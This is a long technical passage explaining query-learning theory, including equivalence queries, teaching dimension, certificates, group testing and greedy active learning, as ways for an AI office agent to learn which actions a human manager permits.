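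Finding the 40-digit password could take about 1.1 trillion queries with membership queries alone, but L* needs at most 42 proposals and roughly 5,500 membership queries. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the overseer's correction when the agent proposes that nothing is accepted, because the only possible counterexample is the password.

### Why proposals alone are not enough

An agent that only proposes whole rules, without asking about single cases, cannot always identify the right rule efficiently. Angluin proved in 1990 that, for finite automata and for DNF formulas, no method that uses only equivalence queries can identify every rule while keeping both the number of queries and the length of the proposals polynomial in the rule's size.

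The proof uses what Angluin calls *approximate fingerprints*. Suppose a manager forbids many combinations of features, each of moderate size. Any reasonably short proposal either forbids some action with very few features or permits some action with nearly all of them. Almost every rule the manager might hold permits the first kind of action and forbids the second. The manager can therefore correct the proposal with an action on which nearly all the candidate rules agree, so the correction eliminates hardly any of them.

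This is consistent with the log₂ N bound for majority vote, because the proof applies only to proposals of manageable size. There are at most 5⁵⁰ × 2⁵ automata with 5 states and 10 types of action, so majority vote would need at most 121 corrections, but the majority of many small automata may itself be an enormous automaton. Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, proved the converse, that any class without approximate fingerprints has a strategy that needs only a moderate number of proposals. A human overseer has to be able to read the proposal, so its length matters at least as much here as in the theorem.

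### Which mistake the overseer points out

These worst cases assume that the manager always picks the least helpful correction, which most managers have no reason to do. In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) instead assume that each correction is picked at random from the proposal's mistakes. For a class of N rules, the expected number of proposals then falls from the order of N in the worst case to at most log₂ N, even if every proposal must come from the class. In the example of the disputed caterer, each incorrect guess is wrong about two suppliers. A random correction has an even chance of naming the caterer, so about two corrections are enough on average.

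Braverman and colleagues show that the corrections need only be *symmetric*, not random. Symmetric means that the manager would point to the same case if the proposal and the true rule changed places. A manager who goes down a fixed checklist and reports the first mistake gives symmetric corrections. With such corrections, the expected number of proposals is at most a constant multiple of the class's *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of corrections that the best learner may need when it can propose any rule at all. That dimension is 1 for a single hidden prohibition and 10 for blocklists of ten features.

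People tend to complain when an agent refuses something it should do, but may not notice when it does something it shouldn't. If the agent guesses "pay everyone except the stationer", the stationer will complain, but whoever manages the dispute with the caterer will not. An overseer who reports only wrongful refusals unintentionally behaves exactly like Angluin's adversary, and the count returns to 1,023.

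A manager who chooses corrections to help the agent can need fewer of them than one who chooses at random. *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* (Kumar, Chen and Singla, 2021) considers rules that forbid a single combination of features and everything riskier. Under worst-case or random corrections, the number needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features. A helpful manager needs only one correction, for example naming an action with exactly the forbidden features. This requires the agent to always propose the narrowest prohibition that fits the corrections so far.

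### Whether a person can check a whole rule

All of these results leave out the work the manager does to look for a mistake. To accept a proposal truthfully, the manager has to be sure that it is right in all 1,024 cases. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect an expert to answer such questions correctly.

An experiment on a related task supports the doubt. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. When the rules allowed the robot to lose, participants were more often wrong than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Translating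 the rules from formulas into English made no significant difference, and participants who knew formal logic were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The rules concerned timing and movement, so they were probably harder to understand than "don't delete data", and we can't assume the 45% applies to office permissions. But the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, and Siu told MIT News that any real system would have much longer ones. The bias towards approval is more worrying, because a mistaken yes to an equivalence query ends the process with a wrong rule. Users do seem to check plans more carefully than single prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but rejecting a plan is easier than confirming that a rule is correct.

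Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several candidate rules, with examples of what each would allow, and asking which one is right. Another option is to ask about fewer cases at a time. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies *local equivalence queries*, which ask whether a proposed rule is right everywhere near one example. For the office agent, "near" could mean differing in at most one feature, so each question would cover eleven cases, which a manager could check one by one. Allowing up to two differences raises the number to 56.

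### Random cases instead of a verdict

In Angluin's own substitute, the agent tests each proposal by drawing actions at random from its actual work and asking the manager about each one. If an answer differs from the proposal, that action serves as the counterexample. If every answer matches, the agent accepts the proposal. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, describe a similar practice in software engineering, where a testing tool stands in for the all-knowing teacher. They note that nobody can be certain the learned model is correct, because the tool can run only a finite number of tests.

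The result is therefore probably approximately correct, with an error of at most ε and a chance of failure of at most δ. For the i-th proposal, the number of random cases is

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉.

The derivation has three steps. If a proposal is wrong on more than a share ε of the agent's work, each random case has a chance of more than ε of exposing it. The chance that all qᵢ cases miss the error is then at most

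(1 − ε)^qᵢ ≤ e^(−ε·qᵢ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ.

The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … is at most δ, however many proposals the agent makes. The term i ln 2 makes later tests stricter, because each new proposal is another chance to accept a bad rule by luck. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) uses the same formula to replace its equivalence queries.

For 1% error and 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the first proposal needs 369 random cases, the second 439, the third 508, the fourth 577 and the tenth 993. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adds up the samples over all rounds and shows that the total can grow with the square of the number of rounds.

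In the example with three forbidden combinations, checking the four proposals could take up to 1,893 random cases. Adding the 30 membership queries makes 1,923 questions, or about 32 hours at a minute each, while asking about all 1,024 cases takes 17 hours and leaves no error. In practice the agent would stop each round at the first mistake. A proposal that is wrong on a fifth of the work fails after about five cases on average, so most of the questions come in the last round. Even so, confirming the fourth proposal takes 577 cases, far more than the 65 questions that settle the rule without any proposals.

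The comparison changes with more features, because the number of random cases tested doesn't depend on how many cases are possible. With 20 features and three forbidden combinations, there are more than a million possible cases, but the overseer answers at most 1,953 questions. For the five-state automaton, five rounds of testing take up to 2,540 random sequences on top of the 300 membership queries.

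| What the overseer's rule could be | Questions about single cases only | With proposals and corrections | With random cases in place of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of 1,024 combinations is forbidden | 1,023 | 1 proposal | 369, with a 30% chance of finding it |
| Three forbidden combinations of ten features | 65 | 4 proposals and 30 questions | up to 1,923 |
| A 40-digit password | about 1.1 trillion | 42 proposals and about 5,500 questions | 369, almost certain to miss it |

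The first and last rows assume that all cases are equally common. Random testing does badly there because the agent needed fewer questions only when the manager could point directly to a rare case. If the forbidden combination comes up once in 1,024 actions, the agent has about a 70% chance of seeing 369 permitted actions in a row and accepting "everything is permitted". That rule meets the 1% standard but misses the only prohibition. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the agent would need 3,067 random draws, or 973 questions if it worked through the cases in a shuffled order.

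An agent that shows the manager a proposed rule and asks what it leaves out should trust a correction more than a reply that nothing is missing. A correction is a judgement about one concrete action, which people can plausibly make. A reply that nothing is missing is reliable only if the manager has searched every case, so the agent should run some further test before it stops asking, even if that is only a single audit at the end.

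## The fewest examples that could settle the rule

Suppose the manager knows the rule and picks the examples, labelling each action permitted or forbidden. A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled cases that fits that rule and no other in the class. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a class as the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most examples:

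TD(C) = max over rules c in C of min { |T| : T is a teaching set for c }.

The manager may choose a different set of examples for each rule, but the set has to settle the rule for any learner that discards the rules the examples contradict. This excludes prearranged codes, such as showing the 17th case on a list to mean the 17th rule, regardless of the case's label.

No agent that asks about single cases can guarantee to find the manager's rule in fewer questions than the teaching dimension, TD(C). If the manager holds the rule that is hardest to teach, the agent must keep asking until no other candidate rule fits the answers. The cases it has asked about, with the manager's answers, are then a teaching set for that rule, and the smallest such set has TD(C) cases.

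### Teaching a blocklist

Take a manager who forbids any action that deletes data, spends money or changes the agent's own permissions. Four examples convey the rule:

- an action with all seven other features, which the manager permits
- an action that only deletes data, which the manager forbids
- an action that only spends money, which the manager forbids
- an action that only changes the agent's permissions, which the manager forbids

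The first example shows that seven features are not on the list, and each of the others shows that one feature is. Three examples would not be enough. Without a permitted action, a list of all ten features would fit the examples. With only two forbidden actions, the agent could take one listed feature from each, and a list of just those would fit too.

Goldman and Kearns's formula for the fewest examples that settle a list of r features out of n is min(r + 1, n). When n is 10, an empty list needs one example and lists of nine or ten features need ten, the most of any list, so the teaching dimension is 10. The agent also needs ten questions when it chooses the cases itself. The manager's knowledge reduces the number of questions from ten to four on the three-feature list, but doesn't reduce it on lists of nine or ten features.

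For rules in which extra risk never turns a no into a yes, the teaching dimension is 462, the same as the number of questions. The hardest such rule needs an example for every case with exactly five or six features, for the same reason the agent had to ask about all of them.

Simpler rules can need far fewer examples. Seven are enough for the earlier manager who forbids irreversible deletion, sending personal data outside the organisation, and any change to the agent's permissions. Three are forbidden actions, each with exactly the features of one prohibition. The other four are the riskiest actions the manager permits, each with every risk feature except one from each prohibition. There are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 ways to choose which features to leave out. Every other case is either riskier than one of the three or less risky than one of the four, so the seven answers settle it. However, a manager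 may find it hard to imagine the four permitted actions, let alone judge them, because each has seven risk features at once.

### Letting the overseer volunteer a prohibition

If the manager forbids exactly one of the 1,024 combinations, a single example of the forbidden combination is enough to settle the rule. An agent that has to find it by asking may need 1,023 questions.

The manager might also permit everything, which adds one more rule to the class. Each permitted example rules out only the rule that forbids that combination, so a manager who permits everything has to show all 1,024, and the teaching dimension rises from 1 to 1,024. No class of 1,025 rules can have a higher teaching dimension, since one example is enough to rule out each competing rule. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension reaches this maximum, removing one particular rule lowers it to 1.

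Inviting overseers to volunteer prohibitions therefore saves many questions when they have one in mind. But if an overseer volunteers nothing, the agent can't conclude that everything is permitted, because the definition doesn't let it infer anything from examples it never received.

Naming some prohibitions doesn't solve this, because it doesn't by itself rule out others. If the manager can have at most five isolated prohibitions and has exactly five, five examples settle the rule. A manager with only four would have to go through all 1,024 cases to show that there is no fifth. The same problem arises with forbidden combinations of features, where Goldman and Kearns's bound requires the learner to know how many combinations there are.

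The cap on prohibitions can greatly change how many examples are needed. Take the earlier example of 40 features in 20 pairs, where the manager forbids every complete pair. If the agent knows that there are at most 20 prohibitions, 60 examples are enough. If it can't rule out a 21st, it needs at least 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, by a lower bound in Lee, Servedio and Wan's *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*. So it helps to ask the manager how many prohibitions there are as well as what they are, though the count is only as reliable as the manager's memory of every prohibition.

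### Why one easy example can take a thousand questions to find

The teaching dimension poorly predicts how many questions an agent needs when it doesn't know which cases to ask about. Hegedüs (1995) corrected this in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* by also considering patterns of answers that no rule in the class would produce. Let h be any labelling of the 1,024 cases, whether or not a rule in the class produces it. The *extended teaching dimension*, ETD, is the smallest number d such that, for every h, there is a set of at most d cases for which at most one rule in the class agrees with h on every case in the set.

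In the example with a single hidden prohibition, let h be "everything is permitted", the labelling that Angluin's adversary followed. It then takes 1,023 cases to rule out all but one rule, so the extended teaching dimension is 1,023, although the teaching dimension is 1.

With N rules in the class and Q the number of membership queries needed, Bshouty and Makhoul, in *On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, give the bounds

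max(ETD, log₂ N) ≤ Q ≤ ETD + (ETD / log₂ ETD) · log₂ N.

They credit the upper bound to Moshkov. A simpler procedure shows why there is an upper bound at all:

1. Label every case by majority vote among the remaining rules.
2. Find a set of at most ETD cases on which at most one remaining rule agrees with that labelling throughout.
3. Ask the manager about those cases. If every answer matches the vote, at most one rule is left. If an answer contradicts the vote, at least half the rules are gone, and the agent starts again with the rest.

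This takes at most about ETD · log₂ N questions. For blocklists, ETD is 10, so the lower bound is 10 and the sharper upper bound is 40. For the single hidden prohibition, the bounds are 1,023 and 2,046. The true number equals the lower bound in both cases, but Bshouty and Makhoul cite classes built by Moshkov that require a number of questions within a constant factor of the upper bound.

### Proving that no rule in the class fits

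For agents that can also propose whole rules, Hegedüs and, independently, Lisa Hellerstein and colleagues found a similar condition, as Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues note in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*. It concerns *certificates*. A certificate is a set of labelled cases that no rule in the class fits, so it proves that a labelling lies outside the class. The certificate size, CS, is the number of cases that suffices for every labelling the agent is not allowed to propose. If proposals have to come from the class, then, as Arias, Feigelson and colleagues (2006) state in *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes*,

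CS ≤ number of queries ≤ CS · log₂ N.

Here the number of queries includes both kinds, as well as the final proposal that the manager accepts.

For blocklists, the certificate size is 3. If the manager permits two actions but forbids a third that only combines their features, no blocklist is consistent with those three answers. The lower and upper bounds on the number of queries are 3 and 30, but the agent needs no more than 11 if it asks ten questions about single features and makes one proposal.

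When exactly one combination is forbidden, the labelling "everything is permitted" lies outside the class, and proving that takes all 1,024 cases. The lower and upper bounds on the number of queries are 1,024 and 10,240, and the lower bound is exact. If the agent may propose "everything is permitted", that labelling no longer needs a certificate. Any other labelling outside the class forbids at least two combinations, so two forbidden cases are enough to prove that it lies outside. The certificate size therefore falls to 2, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a single proposal reveals the prohibition.

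| What the manager's rule could be | Teaching dimension | Certificate size | Extended teaching dimension | Questions about single cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed feature forbids the action | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one combination is forbidden | 1 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| At most one combination is forbidden | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| An extra risk feature never turns a no into a yes | 462 | 2 | 462 | 462 |

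*A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries* (Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro) describes the extended teaching dimension as "sort of a maximum" of the other two. The second and third rows illustrate this. Both classes need about a thousand questions, one because showing that a labelling is outside the class takes so many cases, and the other because one rule inside the class is so hard to teach. An agent that can propose rules avoids the second difficulty, because the manager can accept "everything is permitted".

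Certificates can also show that an assumption about the manager is false. Suppose the agent believes there are at most three forbidden combinations of features, but there are four or more. Arias and colleagues' construction exposes the error with at most ten cases. Four are forbidden actions, each with exactly the features of a different forbidden combination. The rest, at most six, are permitted actions, each made of the features that two of those four share. If there were only three forbidden combinations, two of the four forbidden actions would have to contain the same one. The action made of their shared features would then contain it too, but the manager permits that action.

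### How hard a typical rule is to teach

A single rule can determine the worst case. When at most one of 1,024 combinations is forbidden, there are 1,025 possible rules. One example is enough for each rule that forbids a combination, but the rule that forbids nothing needs all 1,024. The average is 2,048/1,025, or just under two.

Lee and colleagues found a similar gap for rules that forbid any of several combinations of features. With n features and at most s combinations, a rule chosen at random from the class needs at most s(n + 5) examples on average, provided n is large enough. For 200 features and up to three combinations, that bound is 615, while the hardest rule needs at least 10,000. The average is low because almost every rule in the class has exactly s combinations. Those rules need at most (n + 1)s examples, because the learner knows that they can't contain another prohibition.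 The remaining rules may need up to 2ⁿ examples each, but there are too few to raise the average much.

This average is a poor basis for planning because it gives every rule equal weight, and nearly all rules with up to s combinations have the full s, each typically involving about half the features. A real manager's prohibitions are more likely to involve two or three features each and to number fewer than the s the agent allows for. The proof treats such rules as negligible. The bound also doesn't apply to the office agent, because with three combinations it holds only for about 180 features or more.

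*Halfspaces* show the same contrast. A halfspace is a points system in which each feature adds or subtracts points, and the manager forbids any action whose total passes a threshold. Such a system can forbid any one of the 1,024 combinations and permit the rest, so a manager who permits everything again has to show all of them. Yet Lee and colleagues cite a 1995 result that, with n yes/no features, the average number of examples needed grows no faster than n².

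Kumar, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries*, consider cases described by d numerical measurements, such as an action's cost or the number of people it reaches. With n cases in general position, meaning that they don't line up in special ways, the averages compare as follows:

- A teacher who knows the rule needs a number of examples proportional to d.
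- A learner that chooses its own questions needs a number proportional to d log n.
- A learner that receives random examples needs a number proportional to n.

In the worst case, all three need a number of examples proportional to n. On average, a learner that doesn't know the rule but chooses its queries well needs only a factor of log n more than the fewest examples that could settle it. The office agent's yes/no combinations are not in general position, so these averages don't directly apply to it.

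### Learners that expect help

The agent can also learn from the manager's choice of examples if it assumes that the manager is trying to help. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, point out that when there is at most one forbidden combination, a helpful teacher would show it. A learner that receives a permitted example instead can conclude from that one example, rather than from 1,024, that nothing is forbidden.

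Their *recursive teaching* model makes this kind of reasoning systematic. The teacher and the learner each sort the rules into layers. They put the rules that need the fewest examples in the first layer, work out which of the remaining rules now need the fewest, put those in the second layer, and repeat. To teach a rule, the teacher only needs to distinguish it from the other rules in its own layer and those in later ones. If at most one combination is forbidden, the 1,024 rules that forbid something form the first layer and need one example each. "Everything is permitted" is then alone in the second layer and needs no examples.

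Two examples are enough to teach a *conjunction*, a rule that forbids an action when a certain set of conditions all hold, regardless of the number of features. To convey "don't send personal data outside the organisation", the manager gives two forbidden actions, one with only the features "contains personal data" and "goes outside the organisation", and one with all ten features. The actions differ on the other eight features, so the agent concludes that those eight don't matter. Under Goldman and Kearns's definition, however, a conjunction of conditions on ten features can need 11 examples.

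*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model in which the teacher and the learner agree on an order of preference among the rules. The learner picks the most preferred rule that fits the examples, so the teacher doesn't have to rule out anything less preferred. With the best order, a finite class of rules takes the same number of examples to teach as in recursive teaching. Extra truthful examples don't mislead the learner, because they can only eliminate wrong rules.

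The models demand different things of the two sides:

| Model | What the learner must do | What the overseer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching dimension | Keep only rules that fit every example | Know the class and find a teaching set |
| Recursive teaching | Sort the class into layers | Sort it into the same layers |
| Preference-based teaching | Pick the most preferred rule that fits | Know the order of preference |

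A human overseer is unlikely to meet the first two requirements without software. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard in general, although a greedy method can find one within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size. Zilles and colleagues note that a human teacher may represent a concept differently from the machine. People also choose examples for reasons other than teaching. A manager might complain about two emails containing customer records because they were the most recent. If both were sent at night, an agent that expects carefully chosen examples would conclude that sending customer records is fine during the day.

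A program that stores the version space can meet any of the three requirements if the class is small enough to handle. A language model fine-tuned on four labelled actions is not guaranteed to meet any of them, because it isn't confined to blocklists and may even get one of the four wrong. The counts therefore apply more naturally to a separate permission checker than to the model's own judgement.

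Preference-based teaching is the most practical of the three, because the agent's order of preference among rules can be a simple default. If the agent prefers the strictest blocklist that fits the examples, the manager can convey any list with a single permitted action that has every feature not on the list. If the manager forgets a harmless feature, the agent will only be too cautious. Gao and colleagues show that when one rule permits everything another does and more, teaching with only permitted or only forbidden examples requires a preference of this sort. This preference doesn't help convey a prohibition on a single isolated action, which could take 1,023 permitted examples.

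### The alignment dimension

An agent that only has to choose an acceptable action may not need to learn the whole rule. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026) study this problem with random examples instead of chosen ones in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. In inference-time alignment, developers leave a model unchanged and select the best of several responses it generates. Earlier theory assumed a reasonably accurate *reward function*, which scores the responses. Hanneke, Wang and Xu ask which classes of reward functions a learner can handle when it must also learn the reward from data.

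In this setting, a reward function labels each response to a task acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0), much as a permission rule labels cases. The model produces an acceptable response with probability at least γ. The learner sees m example tasks, each with k responses and their labels. It must then, with probability at least 1 − ε, choose an acceptable response from k candidates for a new task. A class of reward functions is *alignment learnable* if finite values of k and m always suffice, whatever level of confidence is required.

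Given d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair are to the same task, there are 2^d ways to choose a winner in every pair. A class of reward functions *shatters* the d pairs if, for each of those ways, some function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The *alignment dimension* of the class is the largest d for which it shatters some set of d pairs, or infinity if there is no largest d. The theorem is that a class is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

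Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite alignment dimension is enough by having the learner compare candidate responses in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. Suppose there are B unacceptable candidates and at least one acceptable one, and the learner gets every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable response right. Each acceptable candidate then wins at least B comparisons, while an unacceptable one can win at most B − 1, so the overall winner must be acceptable. The number of candidates, k, needs to be at least (1/γ) ln(2/ε), where γ is the share of responses that are acceptable and ε is the tolerated error rate. If half of all responses are acceptable and ε is 1%, that is 11 candidates. With alignment dimension d and chance of failure δ, the number of example tasks grows roughly as (k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ)). If the dimension is infinite, there are always so many independent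 pairs that new candidates usually come from pairs the learner has never seen, and its choice is no better than a coin toss.

For an office agent choosing among the 1,024 kinds of action for a single task, the alignment dimension is 512 if the rule could be anything. It is 1 if the rule forbids exactly one kind of action, because no such rule can reject an action in each of two separate pairs. If every rule the manager might hold allows the agent to save a draft, the agent can do so whenever that is an option, without learning the rest of the rule.

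The theorem settles which classes are learnable in this setting, but not the smallest number of examples they require. It also assumes that the true reward function belongs to the class and that the labels mark each response as acceptable or not. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the more common kind of preference data, in which people say which of two responses is better and rewards have more than two levels.

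## Choosing each question to rule out the most candidates

An agent that has to choose its own questions can extend the bisection of a spending limit to any class of rules:

1. Give each rule in the version space a weight, which is the chance that it is the manager's rule.
2. For each case, add up the weights of the rules that forbid it.
3. Ask about the case whose total is closest to half of the remaining weight.
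4. Discard the rules that disagree with the answer, and start again with the rest.

If all the rules are equally likely, the agent looks for a case that about half of them forbid, a method known as *generalised binary search*. Nowak's *Generalized Binary Search* shows that ordinary binary search extends to other yes/no rules when the rules and the questions meet certain geometric conditions. The ten-question searches for a blocklist and for a spending limit are both special cases.

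### How close the method comes to the best strategy

Generalised binary search is *greedy*, meaning that it looks only one question ahead. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved a limit on what this costs. Let Q* be the lowest average number of questions that any strategy can achieve, and let p_min be the weight of the least likely rule. The greedy strategy then needs, on average, at most

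4 Q* ln(1/p_min)

questions. With N equally likely rules this is 4 Q* ln N, so for 1,024 rules the greedy average is at most 28 times the best one.

The logarithm comes from how fast the remaining weight shrinks. If rules with a share p of the weight forbid a case, asking about it eliminates 2p(1 − p) of the weight on average, which is half for an even split and about 1/512 when only one rule in 1,024 forbids the case. If some strategy needs only Q* questions on average, at least one available question must eliminate a share of roughly 1/Q*, and the greedy choice eliminates at least as much. If every question did this well, a share of about e^(−t/Q*) would remain after t questions, falling to 1/N after about Q* ln N questions. Later questions are the harder part of the proof because the remaining rules may be unusually difficult to separate.

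Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, reach a similar guarantee from diminishing returns, meaning that asking a question later is expected to eliminate no more of the original weight than asking it now. Their factor is (ln(1/p_min) + 1)², or about 63 for 1,024 equally likely rules, which they acknowledge is weaker than the best known result. But their argument also covers cases where some questions are harder to get answered than others, such as one that only the finance director can answer.

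Some logarithmic factor is unavoidable. Suppose the manager follows one of several departmental policies, each with many variants that a few questions would separate. Finding out the department first may take fewer questions overall, but a greedy agent will put it off if the questions that identify the department eliminate few rules at the start. Dasgupta constructs classes of 2n + 1 rules with unequal weights for which the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and the greedy one averages at least n/2. With 201 rules, the greedy strategy therefore averages at least 50 questions.

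A cleverer method would not help in general, because beating a logarithmic factor is NP-hard when the weights are unequal, as Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) note in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*. For equal weights, they prove that the greedy strategy is within a smaller factor, of order log N / log Q*, and that this is the best possible guarantee for that strategy. The factor shrinks as the problem gets harder, so if even the best strategy needs about √N questions, the greedy one needs at most a constant multiple of that number.

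### A hundred features, three of which forbid

Suppose the agent's actions have 100 possible risk features and the manager forbids any action with at least one of three particular features. Asking about one feature at a time can take 99 questions, after which the last feature follows from the rest. But there are only

C(100, 3) = 161,700

possible rules, so the counting bound is 18. This is Dorfman's blood-testing problem with features in place of recruits, and the solution is again to test many at once.

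The agent first proposes an action with 20 of the features. The manager permits it only if all three forbidden features are among the other 80, which is true of C(80, 3) = 82,160 rules, or 50.8%. Suppose the forbidden features are numbers 7, 45 and 83. The first five questions could then be:

| Features of the proposed action | Manager's answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | forbidden | 79,540 |
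| 1 to 9 | forbidden | 40,215 |
| 1 to 4 | permitted | 21,395 |
| 5 and 6 | permitted | 12,559 |
| 7 | forbidden | 4,278 |

The agent now knows that feature 7 forbids an action and that the other two forbidding features are among features 8 to 100. Its sixth question covers features 8 to 34, which splits the 4,278 remaining rules into 2,145 and 2,133. It continues this way and identifies feature 45 after 11 questions and feature 83 after 17.

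*The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge, 2013) describes a method due to Hwang that needs at most log₂ C(N, K) + K questions to find K forbidden features among N. In this example the limit is 20 questions, compared with 21 for bisecting to find one forbidden feature at a time. With 1,000 features, Hwang's method needs at most 30.

Both methods depend on prohibitions being rare. If 50 of the 100 features forbid an action, the counting bound is 97 questions, so combining features saves almost none. Stopping early is also risky. Baldassini and colleagues prove that, when all sets of three are equally likely, an agent that has asked T questions can name the right set with probability at most 2^T / C(N, K), which is 0.6% after ten questions.

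The agent doesn't have to know in advance that three features forbid an action. *Group Testing* (2019) points out that one test of a whole group can confirm that the group contains none of the items being sought. If the agent begins each search by asking about all the remaining features together, it needs at most 25 questions, and the last one confirms that no other feature forbids an action. When the forbidden combinations were isolated, this confirmation took up to 1,024 questions.

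Counting questions overstates how much effort the manager saves. An action with 20 risk features is hard to imagine, so the agent would do better to ask, "Is anything on this list off limits?", which is equivalent for a blocklist. But the 17 questions above list 153 features in total, compared with 99 when the agent asks about one feature at a time. The method saves the manager effort only if reading a list of 20 features is much easier than answering 20 separate questions.

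### Where no question splits the rules well

With a single hidden prohibition, every question splits the rules equally badly, so a greedy agent has no reason to prefer one question over another. Dasgupta generalises the example to any fixed number of isolated prohibitions. With three prohibitions among 1,024 cases, the counting bound is 28 questions, but finding all three takes about 769 on average, in any order. The agent could find three forbidden features quickly because one question can test many features at once, but each action is only one combination of features, so a question can test only one combination.

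Halfspaces, the points systems that forbid an action if its total score passes a threshold, can be just as difficult with only two measurements. Suppose the manager's score is a weighted sum of an action's cost and the number of people it reaches. The agent's 1,000 routine actions range from cheap messages that reach large groups to expensive purchases that affect nobody else, and on a graph they lie along a curve that bulges outward. For any one of these actions, some choice of weights and threshold forbids it and permits the other 999. Another choice permits all of them. If the answer is always "permitted", the agent therefore has to ask about every action. Dasgupta proves this for any set of points on a circle.

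Most rules of this kind are much easier to find. On the circle, the forbidden actions form a continuous stretch, and Dasgupta shows that finding a stretch of k actions out of m takes at most about

2(m/k + log₂ k)

questions. The agent asks at regular intervals until it hits the stretch, then bisects to find each end. For 250 forbidden actions out of 1,000, the bound is 24. If every possible rule is equally likely, the average grows only with log m. The expensive rules are those that forbid very little, which may be common in practice if most of an agent's routine work is harmless.

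### Comparisons and questions about groups of cases

Different kinds of question can restore the saving. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, let the learner also ask which of two cases is closer to the boundary between permitted and forbidden. The office agent might ask, "You'd allow both of these, but which one worries you more?" With two measurements per action, one round goes as follows:

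1. The agent picks 30 undecided actions at random and asks whether each is permitted.
2. With at most 30 comparisons, it finds the permitted action closest to being forbidden and the forbidden action closest to being permitted.
3. Lines drawn from each of these two to its neighbours in the sample mark out a wedge pointing away from the boundary. Every action in the wedge must have the same label as the one at its tip.

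The expected number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. This can fail with three or more measurements. Kane and colleagues construct cases that every candidate rule ranks in the same order, so comparing them doesn't help identify the right rule. Comparisons help again if the cases are combinations of N yes/no features. Questions about single cases may then have to cover all 2^N combinations, but with comparisons the number of questions grows roughly as N², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 features, 2^N is more than a million and N² is 400. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) obtains similar savings with more measurements if the cases are reasonably well spread out.

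An agent can also ask whether everything in a group of cases is permitted. If exactly one of 1,024 combinations is prohibited, the agent can ask about half of them, then keep halving whichever group contains the prohibition, and find it in ten questions. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, call these *region queries*. The answer to a region query is only yes or no, without the counterexample that an equivalence query can return.

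For a score based on two measurements, they show that two lines can always divide the undecided actions into four regions with about a quarter of the actions in each. The boundary of the manager's rule is a third straight line, which can pass through at most three of the four regions, so at least one region is entirely permitted or entirely forbidden. The agent can find such a region with at most eight region queries, asking whether everything in each region is permitted and whether everything in it is forbidden. It then repeats the process with the remaining actions. For 1,000 actions this takes at most about 150 queries, even with the outward-bulging curve that could otherwise require asking about all 1,000.

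Kontonis and colleagues prove that, for any class of rules, region queries can settle n cases in a number of questions proportional to d log n. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The regions need to be only moderately more complicated than the rules. For some classes, much simpler regions would make the number of questions grow as a power of n.

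An overseer has to understand a question to answer it correctly. Kane and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum as evidence that algorithms with too rich a set of questions can perform poorly in practice. A region such as "anything that only reads files" is easy to describe and judge, but a region made of 512 unrelated combinations is not, and a manager who overlooks one of them will give a wrong answer. Comparisons are easier, but they assume that the manager judges every action on a single scale of concern, which may not be true of someone who objects to one particular supplier.

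### What the agent knows beforehand

The counting bound treats every rule as equally plausible. If the agent knows that some rules are more likely, it can need fewer questions on average. When rule h has probability p(h), the average number of yes/no questions is at least the *entropy*,

H = Σ p(h) log₂(1/p(h)).

With N equally likely rules the entropy is log₂ N, and with any other probabilities it is lower.

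Suppose the manager with a single hidden prohibition resembles other managers, for whom the forbidden combination is one of ten notorious ones, such as deleting production data irreversibly, nine times in ten. The other 1,014 combinations share the remaining tenth evenly. The entropy falls from 10 bits to about 4.5. An agent that asks about the notorious combinations first needs about 57 questions on average, compared with 512 before. It can't get close to 4.5 by asking about single combinations, because each answer provides too little information. An evenly split question provides one bit, but a question with a 9% chance of "forbidden" provides about 0.44 bits, and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance provides about 0.011.

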